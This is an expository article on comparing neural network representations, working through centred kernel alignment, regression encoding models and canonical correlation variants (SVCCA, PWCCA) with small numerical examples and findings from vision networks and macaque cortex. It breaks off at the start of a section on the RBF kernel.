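# Representational similarity metrics for neural networks: centred kernel alignment, linear encoding models and canonical correlation compared

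## What it means to compare two networks' representations

A representational similarity metric is a formula that scores how similarly two artificial neural networks, or two layers of one network, respond to the same inputs. An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights, starting from random values, until the last layer gives the desired answers. Two networks can give the same answers even when their intermediate layers produce very different numbers, and similarity metrics help determine whether those differences are substantive or only differences of form.

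*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) describes more than thirty metrics for comparing representations. Linear regression and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) rescale and mix the dimensions of one representation to fit the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two without fitting one to the other. These approaches reflect a disagreement about what should count as a difference between networks.

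### The representation matrix

A researcher gives both networks the same n examples and records the activations of one layer in each. The first network's activations form a matrix X with n rows, one for each example, and p1 columns, one for each unit. The second network's activations form a matrix Y with n rows and p2 columns. These matrices are the two representations, and their columns are the features. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same example, but the columns have no such correspondence, and p1 and p2 may differ.

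Convolutional layers, common in image networks, apply the same weights at every position of an image, so each image yields a grid of activations for each set of weights, or channel. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to arrange these grids in a matrix. When both matrices come from the same layer, one can treat each position as a further example, which multiplies n by the number of positions. Otherwise one can flatten each image's grids into one long row, which multiplies p by that number instead. In the networks trained for *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), the first layer has 96 channels at 55 by 55 positions, so flattening it would give 290,400 features per image.

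The last step is to centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean from that column, so that every feature averages zero over the n examples. A constant offset in a unit's output then has no effect on the comparison.

### Why matching unit with unit fails

Comparing X and Y column by column can fail when the same units appear in a different order. Suppose we copy a network and reorder the units in one layer, keeping each unit's incoming and outgoing weights attached. If three units respond to an example with 5, 0 and 2, the same layer in the copy might give 0, 2 and 5. The copy computes exactly the same function, but the first column of X may be uncorrelated with the first column of Y. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, this symmetry holds whatever nonlinear function the units apply, and a layer of p units has p! orderings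 (3,628,800 for ten units).

One could first reorder one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible. Li and colleagues tried this with four networks of the same design, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection from different initialisations. All four classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of test images correctly. For each first-layer unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activations correlated most with its own. The best pairs correlated at nearly 1 but the worst at about 0.3, so some units had no close match. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same content. If one used six units for faces and the other five, any one-to-one match would leave a unit unpaired.

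*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) attributes the mismatch entirely to training, which gives the same structure different coordinates in each run. The unmatched units are consistent with this explanation, since a group of units can jointly encode information that no single unit does. But they are also consistent with real differences in what the networks learned. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a metric that compares whole layers.

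### Rotations and stretches

The variance of a feature is roughly the average squared distance of its values from their mean. The n rows of X form a cloud of points in a space with one axis for each feature. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud spreads most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each component has a singular value, which measures the cloud's extent along it. The variance along a component is the square of its singular value divided by n − 1.

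Four examples and two features are enough to show what can happen to such a cloud.

| | Original | Rotated by 45° | Second feature stretched threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example a | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) | (3, 0) |
| Example b | (−3, 0) | (−2.12, −2.12) | (−3, 0) |
| Example c | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 3) |
| Example d | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −3) |
| Distance a to b | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Distance c to d | 2 | 2 | 6 |
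| Singular values | 4.24, 1.41 | 4.24, 1.41 | 4.24, 4.24 |
| Share of variance | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 50%, 50% |

The rotation changes every activation and mixes the two features, but it preserves all distances between examples. The stretch leaves two of the examples in place but changes the shape of the cloud. Examples c and d, which were close together, are now as far apart as a and b.

An orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of the units, replaces X with XQ, where Q is a square matrix with QᵀQ = I. It preserves the inner products between examples, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. An invertible linear transformation replaces X with XA, where A is any invertible square matrix. It can stretch and skew the cloud but not flatten it. Every such A amounts to a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection. A metric that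 is unaffected by both orthogonal transformations and unequal stretches is therefore unaffected by every invertible linear transformation, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out.

A metric is invariant to a change if the change leaves its score the same. A flexible metric is invariant to any invertible linear change in at least one of the two representations. CCA is invariant to such changes in both, and regression only in the representation it predicts from. An inflexible metric, of which CKA is the main example, is invariant only to rotations, reflections, shifts and overall scaling. Linear CKA, regression and CCA all give 1 for the original and rotated clouds above. For the original and stretched clouds, regression and CCA still give 1, but linear CKA gives 0.78.

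In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) order the metrics that fit a mapping by how flexible the mapping is, from pairing up units, through rotation (orthogonal Procrustes), to any linear map. SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first drops low-variance principal components, keeps CCA's invariance to an invertible linear transformation only if the transformation does not alter which components SVCCA drops.

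### The argument over which changes matter

Flexible metrics are justified because the next layer can undo an invertible linear transformation of its input. Suppose that layer computes σ(XW + b), where X is its input, W its weights, b its constant offsets and σ a nonlinear function. If an invertible matrix A turns X into XA, replacing W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged, since XA · A⁻¹W = XW. Raghu and colleagues therefore treat a layer as the set of all weighted sums of its features. They trained two small networks from different initialisations on the same task and plotted the most active units of each. The units looked different, but the directions that SVCCA aligned were nearly identical apart from their sign. In a further test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they restricted a layer of 512 units to 25 directions found by SVCCA, and the network kept nearly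 all its accuracy.

An inflexible metric can also score two networks as different when they compute exactly the same function. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) applied random rescalings of this type to three ImageNet networks and compared each with its rescaled copy on 25,000 images. CKA, corrected for sampling bias, was between 0.90 and 0.94, whereas CCA would have been exactly 1. The shortfall depends on the rescaling factors, which Armenta drew between 0 and 2. It is also small compared with the gap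 between a trained network and an untrained one of the same design, for which CKA was at most 0.06.

Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra of the next layer but argue that it leaves out training. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, depends on scale. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) show how this works in a linear model. Along each principal component of the input, the distance between the current weight and its final value shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the squared singular value. In the original cloud, λ is 18 for the long direction and 2 for the short one, so the model takes nine times as long to learn along the short direction. In the stretched cloud, it learns along both at the same speed.

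Whitening, a stretch that gives all components equal variance, removes this ordering. For networks with a fully connected first layer, Wadia and colleagues prove that whitening the training and test inputs together leaves the network unable to generalise when there are at least as many features as examples. They expect almost no harm when examples far outnumber features. By contrast, rotating the activations does not change how likely a network is to follow a given course of training, provided the initial weights favour no direction.

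The rescaled copies were constructed, so whether training produces such distortions is an empirical question. Kornblith and colleagues coloured each CIFAR-10 test image by its position on the first two principal components of a layer, then plotted the same images on the first two components of that layer in a network trained from a different initialisation. The two arrangements looked much the same. In the last layer before the output, the networks shared about ten directions, as many as there are classes, and these were mainly the large components. A flexible metric does not reflect this regularity, because it gives the same score to networks that share only their large components and to networks that share only their small ones. Kornblith and colleagues also make the practical objection that such a metric gives all full-rank representations the same score once a layer has as many features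 as there are examples.

However, large components are an imperfect guide to what a network computes. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. A metric that weights directions by variance would give almost the same score whether or not a second network had learned the hard property.

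In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) describe both kinds of measure in terms of linear readouts. A readout is a weighted sum of a layer's features, fitted to reproduce a target signal. They fit the best readout from each network to the same target, then average the agreement between the two readouts over many random targets. The normalised result is linear CKA if the fit penalises the size of the weights, and the mean squared CCA correlation if it penalises the size of the readout's output instead. In the original cloud, a readout needs a weight three times as large to get the same signal from the short direction as from the long one. CKA penalises that larger weight and CCA does not. Choosing an invariance therefore means choosing whether to measure if information is present in a layer or how easily a later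 layer could extract it.

This distinction affects model selection. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) uses simulated data with a known source to compare regression with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of dissimilarities between examples. Whitening the features made RSA worse at identifying the right model but did not change regression's performance.

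Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the dispute matters less than it seems when the task is hard. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, and the task uses every unit in the earlier layer, then the units of that layer must match one to one, apart from scale. On their account, a flexible metric therefore loses little strictness. CKA, by contrast, can change even when a network's function does not, as when a unit is duplicated and its outgoing weights are split between the two copies. The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that networks have no idle or redundant units, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains come close enough to meeting it.

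### What researchers ask of the scores

Studies in this field address three practical questions. The first is which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another. Layer numbers are not enough to determine this when the networks differ in depth. The second is whether the initialisation changes what a network learns or only how the network arranges it. The third is whether a metric can distinguish between architectures, the overall designs of networks. Wu and colleagues tested this with 35 vision models trained on the same photographs, reasoning that a useful metric should give higher scores to models that share an architecture and a training method than to models that do not.

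Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks compute their answers, so it matters to them whether networks with different initialisations learn similar representations. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) defines universality, or convergent learning, as the conjecture that different models learn very similar representations from similar data. If this is true, a mechanism found in one network is likely to appear in others; otherwise, each new training run may need its own analysis.

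Neuroscientists use the same tools to compare networks with brains. The usual method is a linear encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain responses from a network's features. Yamins and Nayebi report that networks that perform better on their tasks generally predict those responses better. Whether this shows that brains and networks solve tasks in similar ways depends partly on the metric. Recordings also capture some neurons more readily than others, and this uneven sampling can shift RSA and CKA scores much as duplicated units do.

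## Linear regression and canonical correlation analysis

Linear regression and CCA both compare networks through weighted sums of features. Regression treats one network's features as fixed targets and fits weights only for the other network, whereas CCA fits weights for both.

### The share of variance that regression explains

Linear regression predicts each feature of X as a weighted sum of the features of Y. The predictions form a matrix YB, where each column of B holds the weights for one feature of X. Least squares uses the B that minimises ‖X − YB‖², the sum of the squared entries of X − YB. If no feature of Y is a weighted sum of the others, the solution is B = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX.

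To see what this does, factor Y into Q_Y R_Y. The columns of Q_Y have length 1, lie at right angles to one another and span the same space as the columns of Y. R_Y is an invertible square matrix that records how to rebuild Y from them. Substituting this into the solution gives

YB = Q_Y R_Y (R_Yᵀ R_Y)⁻¹ R_Yᵀ Q_Yᵀ X = Q_Y Q_Yᵀ X.

R_Y cancels out, and what remains is the projection of X's columns onto the space that Y's columns span. The errors are at right angles to this projection, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of X is the squared length of the projection plus the squared length of the errors. Multiplying by Q_Y does not change lengths, so the projection's squared length is ‖Q_YᵀX‖². The share of variance explained is therefore

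R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖².

Kornblith and colleagues, who give this derivation, note that any orthonormal basis for Y's columns gives the same result. An invertible linear change to Y therefore has no effect on the score. The formula keeps X's variances, so X's high-variance components count for more than its low-variance ones. R² cannot fall below 0 on the examples used for the fit, but it can on new examples, where predictions can be worse than guessing the mean. Klabunde and colleagues list the measure as having no lower bound, which is true only for new examples.

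The four-example cloud from the previous section can serve as X, with a second network's responses as Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Example a | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Example b | (−3, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| Example c | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Example d | (0, −1) | (0, −3) |

The first feature of X is three times the first feature of Y, so regression predicts it perfectly. The second feature of X has a correlation of 1/3 with the second feature of Y and 0 with the first, so regression explains 1/9 of its variance. The squared entries of X sum to 18 for the first feature and 2 for the second. R² is therefore (18 + 2/9) / 20, or about 0.91.

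### What a high score in one direction means

Predicting Y from X gives a very different result. The correlations between features are the same, but the perfectly predicted feature now has a sum of squares of 2 and the poorly predicted one has 18, so R² is (2 + 2) / 20, or 0.20. The direction that the two networks share has the largest sum of squares in X and the smallest in Y.

A high R² for predicting X from Y means that weighted sums of Y's features can reproduce most of the variance in X. Features of Y that are unrelated to X do not lower this score. If Y held all of X's features and a thousand unrelated ones, R² would still be 1, and only the reverse regression, predicting Y from X, would reveal the extra features.

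Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found such asymmetry between vision networks and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of the visual system. Networks whose features explained about 50 per cent of the variance in IT responses often contained units that those responses could not predict. Between two monkeys, however, prediction was symmetric. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the asymmetry arises because some dimensions of the networks have no counterpart in the brain recordings. In York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Kar says the approach helps identify which parts of a network truly match brain activity.

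How variance is spread across a network's principal components also affects the asymmetry. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained image networks with an added penalty that controlled how steeply variance falls from one component to the next. They compared one layer with 168 recording sites in macaque IT cortex, using 3,200 images. The recordings explained on average 12 per cent of a unit's variance in the network without the penalty and 29 per cent in the networks with the steepest fall, although those networks predicted the neurons modestly worse. In the steepest networks, the asymmetry reversed for the fifth of units that the recordings predicted best, with 45 per cent of variance explained from brain to network and 37 per cent from network to brain.

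This gain does not necessarily mean that the networks became more like the brain, because their variance also became concentrated in fewer directions, which left less for the recordings to explain. The 168 recording sites can also span at most 168 directions, so they cannot fully account for a layer that varies in more.

An asymmetry in linear prediction also does not show which representation came first or which was computed from the other. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) gives an example with two successive layers, the later computed from the earlier. The earlier layer holds (x, 0), where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the later layer holds (x, M(x² − 1)), where M is a constant. The later layer contains x exactly, so it predicts the earlier one with an R² of 1. The earlier layer predicts x but cannot linearly predict x² − 1, because the two are uncorrelated.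 The later layer's first feature has variance 1 and its second has variance 2M², so R² in this direction is 1 / (1 + 2M²), which is 0.11 when M is 2.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends mapping in both directions when comparing a model with a brain, because that is how one would compare two brains.

### Regression as an encoding model

Neuroscientists usually fit one target at a time, such as a neuron, an electrode or a voxel (a small cube of tissue in a brain scan). Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, applied this procedure to an artificial network in place of the brain, so they knew which model was correct. They recorded activations from one layer of a source network and compressed them with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances between examples. For 3,000 images, this left 6,862 dimensions.

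Han and colleagues then fitted a separate ridge regression for each target unit. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the squared prediction error. This favours small weights and gives a unique solution even when features outnumber examples, although the choice of λ affects the score. They used nested cross-validation to choose λ and test the fit. They divided the images into five parts, fitted the weights on four and predicted responses to the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test set. Within each training set, they used a further four-way split to select λ from five values between 0.01 and 100.

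A target unit's score is the Pearson correlation between its predicted and actual responses to the held-out images. Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 target units per layer and used their median score as the score for a pair of layers. They scored a whole source network against a target layer by taking the highest score among the source network's layers.

Rotating X can change the median correlation but not R², because R² pools the variance of all targets, whereas the median gives every unit equal weight and so depends on which directions the units encode. In the example above, regression on Y predicts the two features of X with correlations of 1 and 1/3, for a median of 0.67. If we rotate X by 45 degrees, it predicts both features with a correlation of 0.95, although R² is still 0.91. This dependence on direction may be appropriate for brains, where individual neurons are physical units.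 *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* favours mapping methods over RSA for this reason, arguing that a good mechanistic model should predict the firing rates of neurons.

For brain scans, *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* describes fitting a separate ridge regression, with its own penalty, for each voxel. Neural recordings vary even when an animal sees the same image twice, and no model could predict that variation. Kostousov and colleagues therefore averaged responses over 50 presentations, kept only sites with a split-half reliability above 0.7, and divided each correlation by the geometric mean of the relevant reliabilities. The corrected score measures how well a model predicts the repeatable part of a response, so it is higher than the raw correlation.

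An early comparison, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, took the median prediction over IT recording sites and averaged it over ten splits of the images. Predictions from three deep networks were about as accurate as predictions from recordings in V4, an earlier visual area. The procedure can also locate the layer that best fits a brain area. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the first half of a network's layers predicted V4 better, and the later layers predicted IT better. The best layers reached noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT. The method remains standard. For example, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* used cross-validated ridge regression to predict IT activity from 162 vision models.

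### Canonical correlations

CCA treats the two networks symmetrically. It takes a weighted sum of each network's features, Xw and Yv, and chooses the weights w and v to maximise the correlation between the two sums across the n examples. This maximum is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The second, ρ₂, is the highest correlation between a new pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own network. The process continues until there are as many canonical correlations as features in the smaller representation.

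A single matrix factorisation gives all of them at once. Write X as Q_X R_X, as we did for Y. Any weighted sum Xw then equals Q_X a, where a = R_X w, and any Yv equals Q_Y b, where b = R_Y v. Since the columns are centred, the correlation between the two sums is the cosine of the angle between them:

corr(Xw, Yv) = aᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The largest possible correlation is the largest singular value of Q_XᵀQ_Y, and the corresponding singular vectors give a and b. Because later sums must be uncorrelated with earlier ones, each new a and b must be at right angles to those already used, so the best remaining choice is the next pair of singular vectors. The canonical correlations are therefore the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. They lie between 0 and 1 and do not involve R_X or R_Y, so an invertible linear change to either representation does not change them.

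Two averages are in common use. If X is the smaller representation, with p1 features, they are

mean correlation = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p1) / p1,

mean squared correlation = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p1²) / p1 = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p1.

Replacing X with Q_X in the regression formula gives the second formula, because the squared entries of Q_X sum to p1. So the mean squared correlation is the R² for predicting X from Y after whitening X. Statisticians also call it Yanai's generalised coefficient of determination. In the example, the canonical correlations are 1 and 1/3, so the mean correlation is 0.67 and the mean squared correlation is 0.56, and swapping the two networks changes neither value.

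CCA is symmetric, but it ignores how much variance each direction explains. It treats the shared direction as equally important to both networks, although that direction holds 90 per cent of the variance in X and only 10 per cent in Y. Kornblith and colleagues add that when some components are much smaller than others, slight perturbations of the data can substantially change the canonical correlations.

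Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three hypothetical representations. A has 50 dimensions. B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B but carry other useful information in C. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C, although A captures all the useful dimensions in B and only a quarter of those in C.

### Truncating and weighting the correlations

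SVCCA addresses this by keeping only the largest principal components of each representation, enough to explain a chosen share of the variance, usually 99 per cent. It then averages the canonical correlations between the retained components. In the hypothetical case, this would remove B's 150 noise dimensions if the noise had low variance.

The published rule is ambiguous. The main text of the SVCCA paper refers to 99 per cent of the variance, but its appendix sums the singular values rather than their squares. Summing singular values gives small components a larger share, so it keeps more of them. In the cloud X, the long direction holds 90 per cent of the variance but only 75 per cent of the summed singular values.

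The choice of threshold can change the SVCCA score. At 99 per cent of either the variance or the summed singular values, SVCCA keeps both directions of X and Y and returns the ordinary mean of 0.67. At 85 per cent of the variance, it keeps only the longest direction of each. Those two directions are uncorrelated, so the score drops to 0, whereas 85 per cent of the summed singular values would still give 0.67. The example is tiny and the results are extreme, but they show how a hard cut-off can discard a direction that is minor in only one of the two networks.

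Raghu and colleagues also made the calculation practical for convolutional layers, whose flattened grids can have hundreds of thousands of features. They apply a Fourier transform to each channel, which rewrites its grid as a sum of waves. If the image set includes every shifted copy of each image and the layers treat image edges as wrapping round, different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the large covariance matrix splits into small blocks, each with one row per channel. The transform is a rotation, so it does not change the canonical correlations.

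Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with weights. They had compared layers partway through training with the same layers at the end, in an image classifier and two language models, and found that many canonical correlations kept changing long after performance had levelled off. To identify the changing directions, they compared each layer early in training with the same layer at the halfway point and took the 100 directions that agreed most and the 100 that agreed least. The directions that agreed most remained stable for the rest of training, while the others quickly lost any correlation with their earlier form. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unstable directions were mostly noise, yet a plain average gives them the same weight as the stable ones.

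Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each canonical correlation ρᵢ a weight αᵢ that reflects how much of the original activations it accounts for. Let hᵢ be the i-th weighted sum from X, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the j-th feature of X. Then αᵢ = Σⱼ|⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where the angle brackets denote an inner product. PWCCA is the weighted average of the correlations, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ.

Morcos and colleagues tested this on artificial representations with 200 features and 2,000 examples, in which the networks shared between 20 and 199 dimensions and the rest were independent noise. As the shared part shrank, the plain mean increasingly underestimated it, PWCCA changed little, and SVCCA fell in between. The test favoured weighting because the noise was designed to have a smaller magnitude than the signal. Morcos and colleagues justify this design by noting that networks usually tolerate the removal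 of small weights. But a small component that matters to the network's output would also receive a low weight.

PWCCA takes its weights from only one representation, so it is asymmetric. In the example it gives 0.83 with weights from X and 0.50 with weights from Y. PWCCA resembles linear regression, and Kornblith and colleagues prove that the two are identical once the weights and correlations are squared.

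The proof uses the factorisations above. Let the new weight αᵢ′ be the sum over features of ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩², and suppose that X has no more features than Y. The vectors hᵢ then form a complete orthonormal basis for the columns of X, so the weights αᵢ′ add up to ‖X‖². When we project hᵢ onto the space that Y's columns span, its length shrinks from 1 to ρᵢ, and the projections of different hᵢ remain at right angles to one another. The part of X that lies along hᵢ has squared length αᵢ′, of which the projection retains αᵢ′ρᵢ². Adding these up gives ‖Q_YᵀX‖² = Σαᵢ′ρᵢ², and therefore

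Σαᵢ′ρᵢ² / Σαᵢ′ = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖² = R².

In the example, the squared weights are 18 and 2 and the squared correlations are 1 and 1/9, which gives the same R² of 0.91. If X has more features than Y, some of its directions have no matching direction in Y. The identity then holds only if the average includes those directions with a correlation of 0.

| Score | Predicting X, or weights from X | Predicting Y, or weights from Y |
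|---|---|---|
| Regression R² | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| PWCCA | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Mean CCA correlation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean squared CCA correlation | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SVCCA, 85% of variance | 0 | 0 |

PWCCA is close to a regression that predicts the representation supplying the weights. The unsquared version sums absolute values across features, so its weights can change when X rotates. Klabunde and colleagues list it as invariant only to shifts and overall scaling. Canonical ridge, another modification, adds a penalty to CCA and connects CCA to both regression and CKA.

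### What the 2017 and 2018 studies found

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA mainly to track how layers change during training. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and a residual network, which has shortcut connections that skip layers. At intervals during training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. Except at the very top, the layers settled into their final form in order, starting with those nearest the input. The order was the same in a language model trained on the Penn Treebank text collection.

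This suggested a training method called Freeze Training, which stops updating each layer after a share of the training time proportional to its depth. The first of ten layers, for example, would stop after a tenth of the time. On average over ten runs, the method reduced computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

They also examined how networks spread information over units. In one layer, keeping the 100 units most important to the top 20 SVCCA directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 directions, so each direction must draw on at least five units on average. They compressed the last five layers of a network to 35% of their original size, with almost no loss of accuracy, by replacing the layers with their leading SVCCA directions.

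Their comparison of separately trained networks gave less support for convergent learning. Two convolutional networks that differed only in initialisation had similar first and last layers but dissimilar middle layers. Similarity between a convolutional and a residual network was noticeable in the lower layers and declined in the higher ones.

Morcos and colleagues asked whether networks that learn a general rule resemble each other more than networks that memorise. They trained one group of five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, and another on the same images with a shared set of randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. For each layer, they averaged the activations over image positions and calculated PWCCA between pairs of networks. The early layers were equally similar in both groups. In the later layers, the generalising networks were clearly more alike, while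 the memorising networks resembled one another no more than they resembled the generalising ones. The output layers of both groups converged on the training images, but only those of the generalising networks converged on new images.

In a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues varied the number of channels in every layer from a quarter to seven times the standard number, again with five networks per size. Wider networks were more alike. The average PWCCA distance (1 minus the score) fell from about 0.47 in the narrowest networks to 0.28 in the widest. In untrained networks it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so the effect came largely from training. For these comparisons, they used a random 128 channels from each network's final layer. They argue that any bias this introduced would have made the wider networks look less similar.

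The distance between networks correlated at −0.96 with their accuracy on new images. Morcos and colleagues propose that similarity could predict accuracy without a separate test set. However, the correlation comes from networks of many sizes, and wider networks were both more similar to each other and more accurate, so it is weak evidence that similarity would predict accuracy among networks of a single size.

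They also trained 200 networks of one design with various initialisations and learning rates (the learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights). PWCCA distances at the eighth layer divided the networks into five clusters that corresponded to learning rate. Earlier work had found nearly the same clusters by measuring how robust each network was to the deletion of its channels. This agreement strongly supports the clusters, since the earlier measure does not involve comparing representations.

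The finding about middle layers has changed most since then. Kornblith and colleagues obtained SVCCA results consistent with those of 2017, and SVCCA did not identify corresponding layers at any truncation threshold they tried. CKA did match the layers of networks with different initialisations, including the middle ones. The earlier measurements were therefore reproducible, but they did not justify concluding that networks learn different things in their middle layers. CKA also found correspondences between different architectures that SVCCA had missed. Its results on width agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues, and also showed that early layers reach their maximum similarity with fewer channels than later layers.

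Other metrics also show early layers settling first, with some qualifications. *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) found this pattern by applying CKA to graphs of which examples a layer groups together. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) introduced CKA as a way to compare the convergence of layers across model sizes in Pythia, a family of language models. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reports that CKA shows the pattern in Pythia, but with its own metric, which compares dictionaries fitted to each layer's activations, it found that only the first two layers settled before the end of training. *Layer by Layer* (2025), using measures of the quality of each layer's representation, likewise reports that Pythia's earliest layers change little after the initial phase and that the middle layers change most.

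Why early layers settle first is less clear. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists several explanations from the literature. Early layers may stay closer to their initial weights, or the error may vary more smoothly with their weights, which would allow fast convergence. A third possibility is that the training signal reaching them fades as the error shrinks, in which case they could stop changing before they had finished learning.

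## Centred kernel alignment and its relation to the other two

CKA measures how similar each pair of examples is within each network, then compares the two sets of similarities. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) therefore place it in a different family from regression and CCA, which learn an explicit mapping between units. Even so, all three scores can be written using one general formula.

### From Gram matrices to a score

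The inner product of two examples is the sum, over features, of the product of their activations. It is large and positive when the same features respond strongly to both examples with the same sign, and negative when the signs are opposite. Computing it for every pair of rows of X gives the n-by-n Gram matrix XXᵀ, and the second network's Gram matrix is YYᵀ. Both matrices have one row and one column per example, however many features the layers have, so one can compare them entry by entry without matching units between the networks.

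These are the Gram matrices of the four-example representations X and Y from the previous section.

| | X: a | X: b | X: c | X: d | Y: a | Y: b | Y: c | Y: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| b | −9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | −2 | −6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| d | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −6 | −6 | 3 | 9 |

Every row sums to 0 because the features are centred. Without centring, a constant that carries no information about the examples can dominate the score. If both networks added 10 to every value of their first feature, each entry in both tables would grow by 100 on average, and the final score would rise from 0.12 to 0.98. One can also centre a Gram matrix K directly by computing HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n and 1 is a column of n ones. This subtracts each entry's row and column means and adds back the overall mean.

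To compare the tables, multiply matching entries and add up the products. For X and Y the total is 40. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. For Gram matrices K and L, it is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Here it equals 40/9, or 4.44.

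Comparing features gives the same number as comparing examples. Moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change its trace, so for centred X and Y

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖².

Each entry of YᵀX is the inner product of one feature of Y with one feature of X. In the example these entries are 6, 0, 0 and 2, and their squares also add up to 40. HSIC is therefore the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of X and every feature of Y. It is 0 when no feature of one network correlates with any feature of the other, but the features can still be dependent, as in the earlier example of x and x² − 1.

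HSIC depends on scale: doubling every activation in X multiplies it by four. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the value each representation gets when compared with itself:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, each treated as a list of n² numbers. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 only when the tables are proportional, meaning that one cloud of points is a rotated, reflected or rescaled copy of the other. In the example, ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √328, so CKA is 40/328, or 0.12. For the same pair, R² was 0.91 in one direction and 0.20 in the other, and the mean squared CCA correlation was 0.56.

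Comparing examples and comparing features give the same result but require different amounts of memory and computation. *SOTAlign* (2026), a method for aligning vision models with language models, uses the feature version to save memory. With 10,000 examples and 512 features per layer, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries and YᵀX has about 262,000. For two flattened convolutional layers with 290,400 features each, YᵀX would have 84 billion entries, and the Gram matrices would be far smaller.

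### The RBF kernel

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two examples and behaves like an inner product, possibly of some longer list of features. Linear CKA uses the ordinary inner product. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

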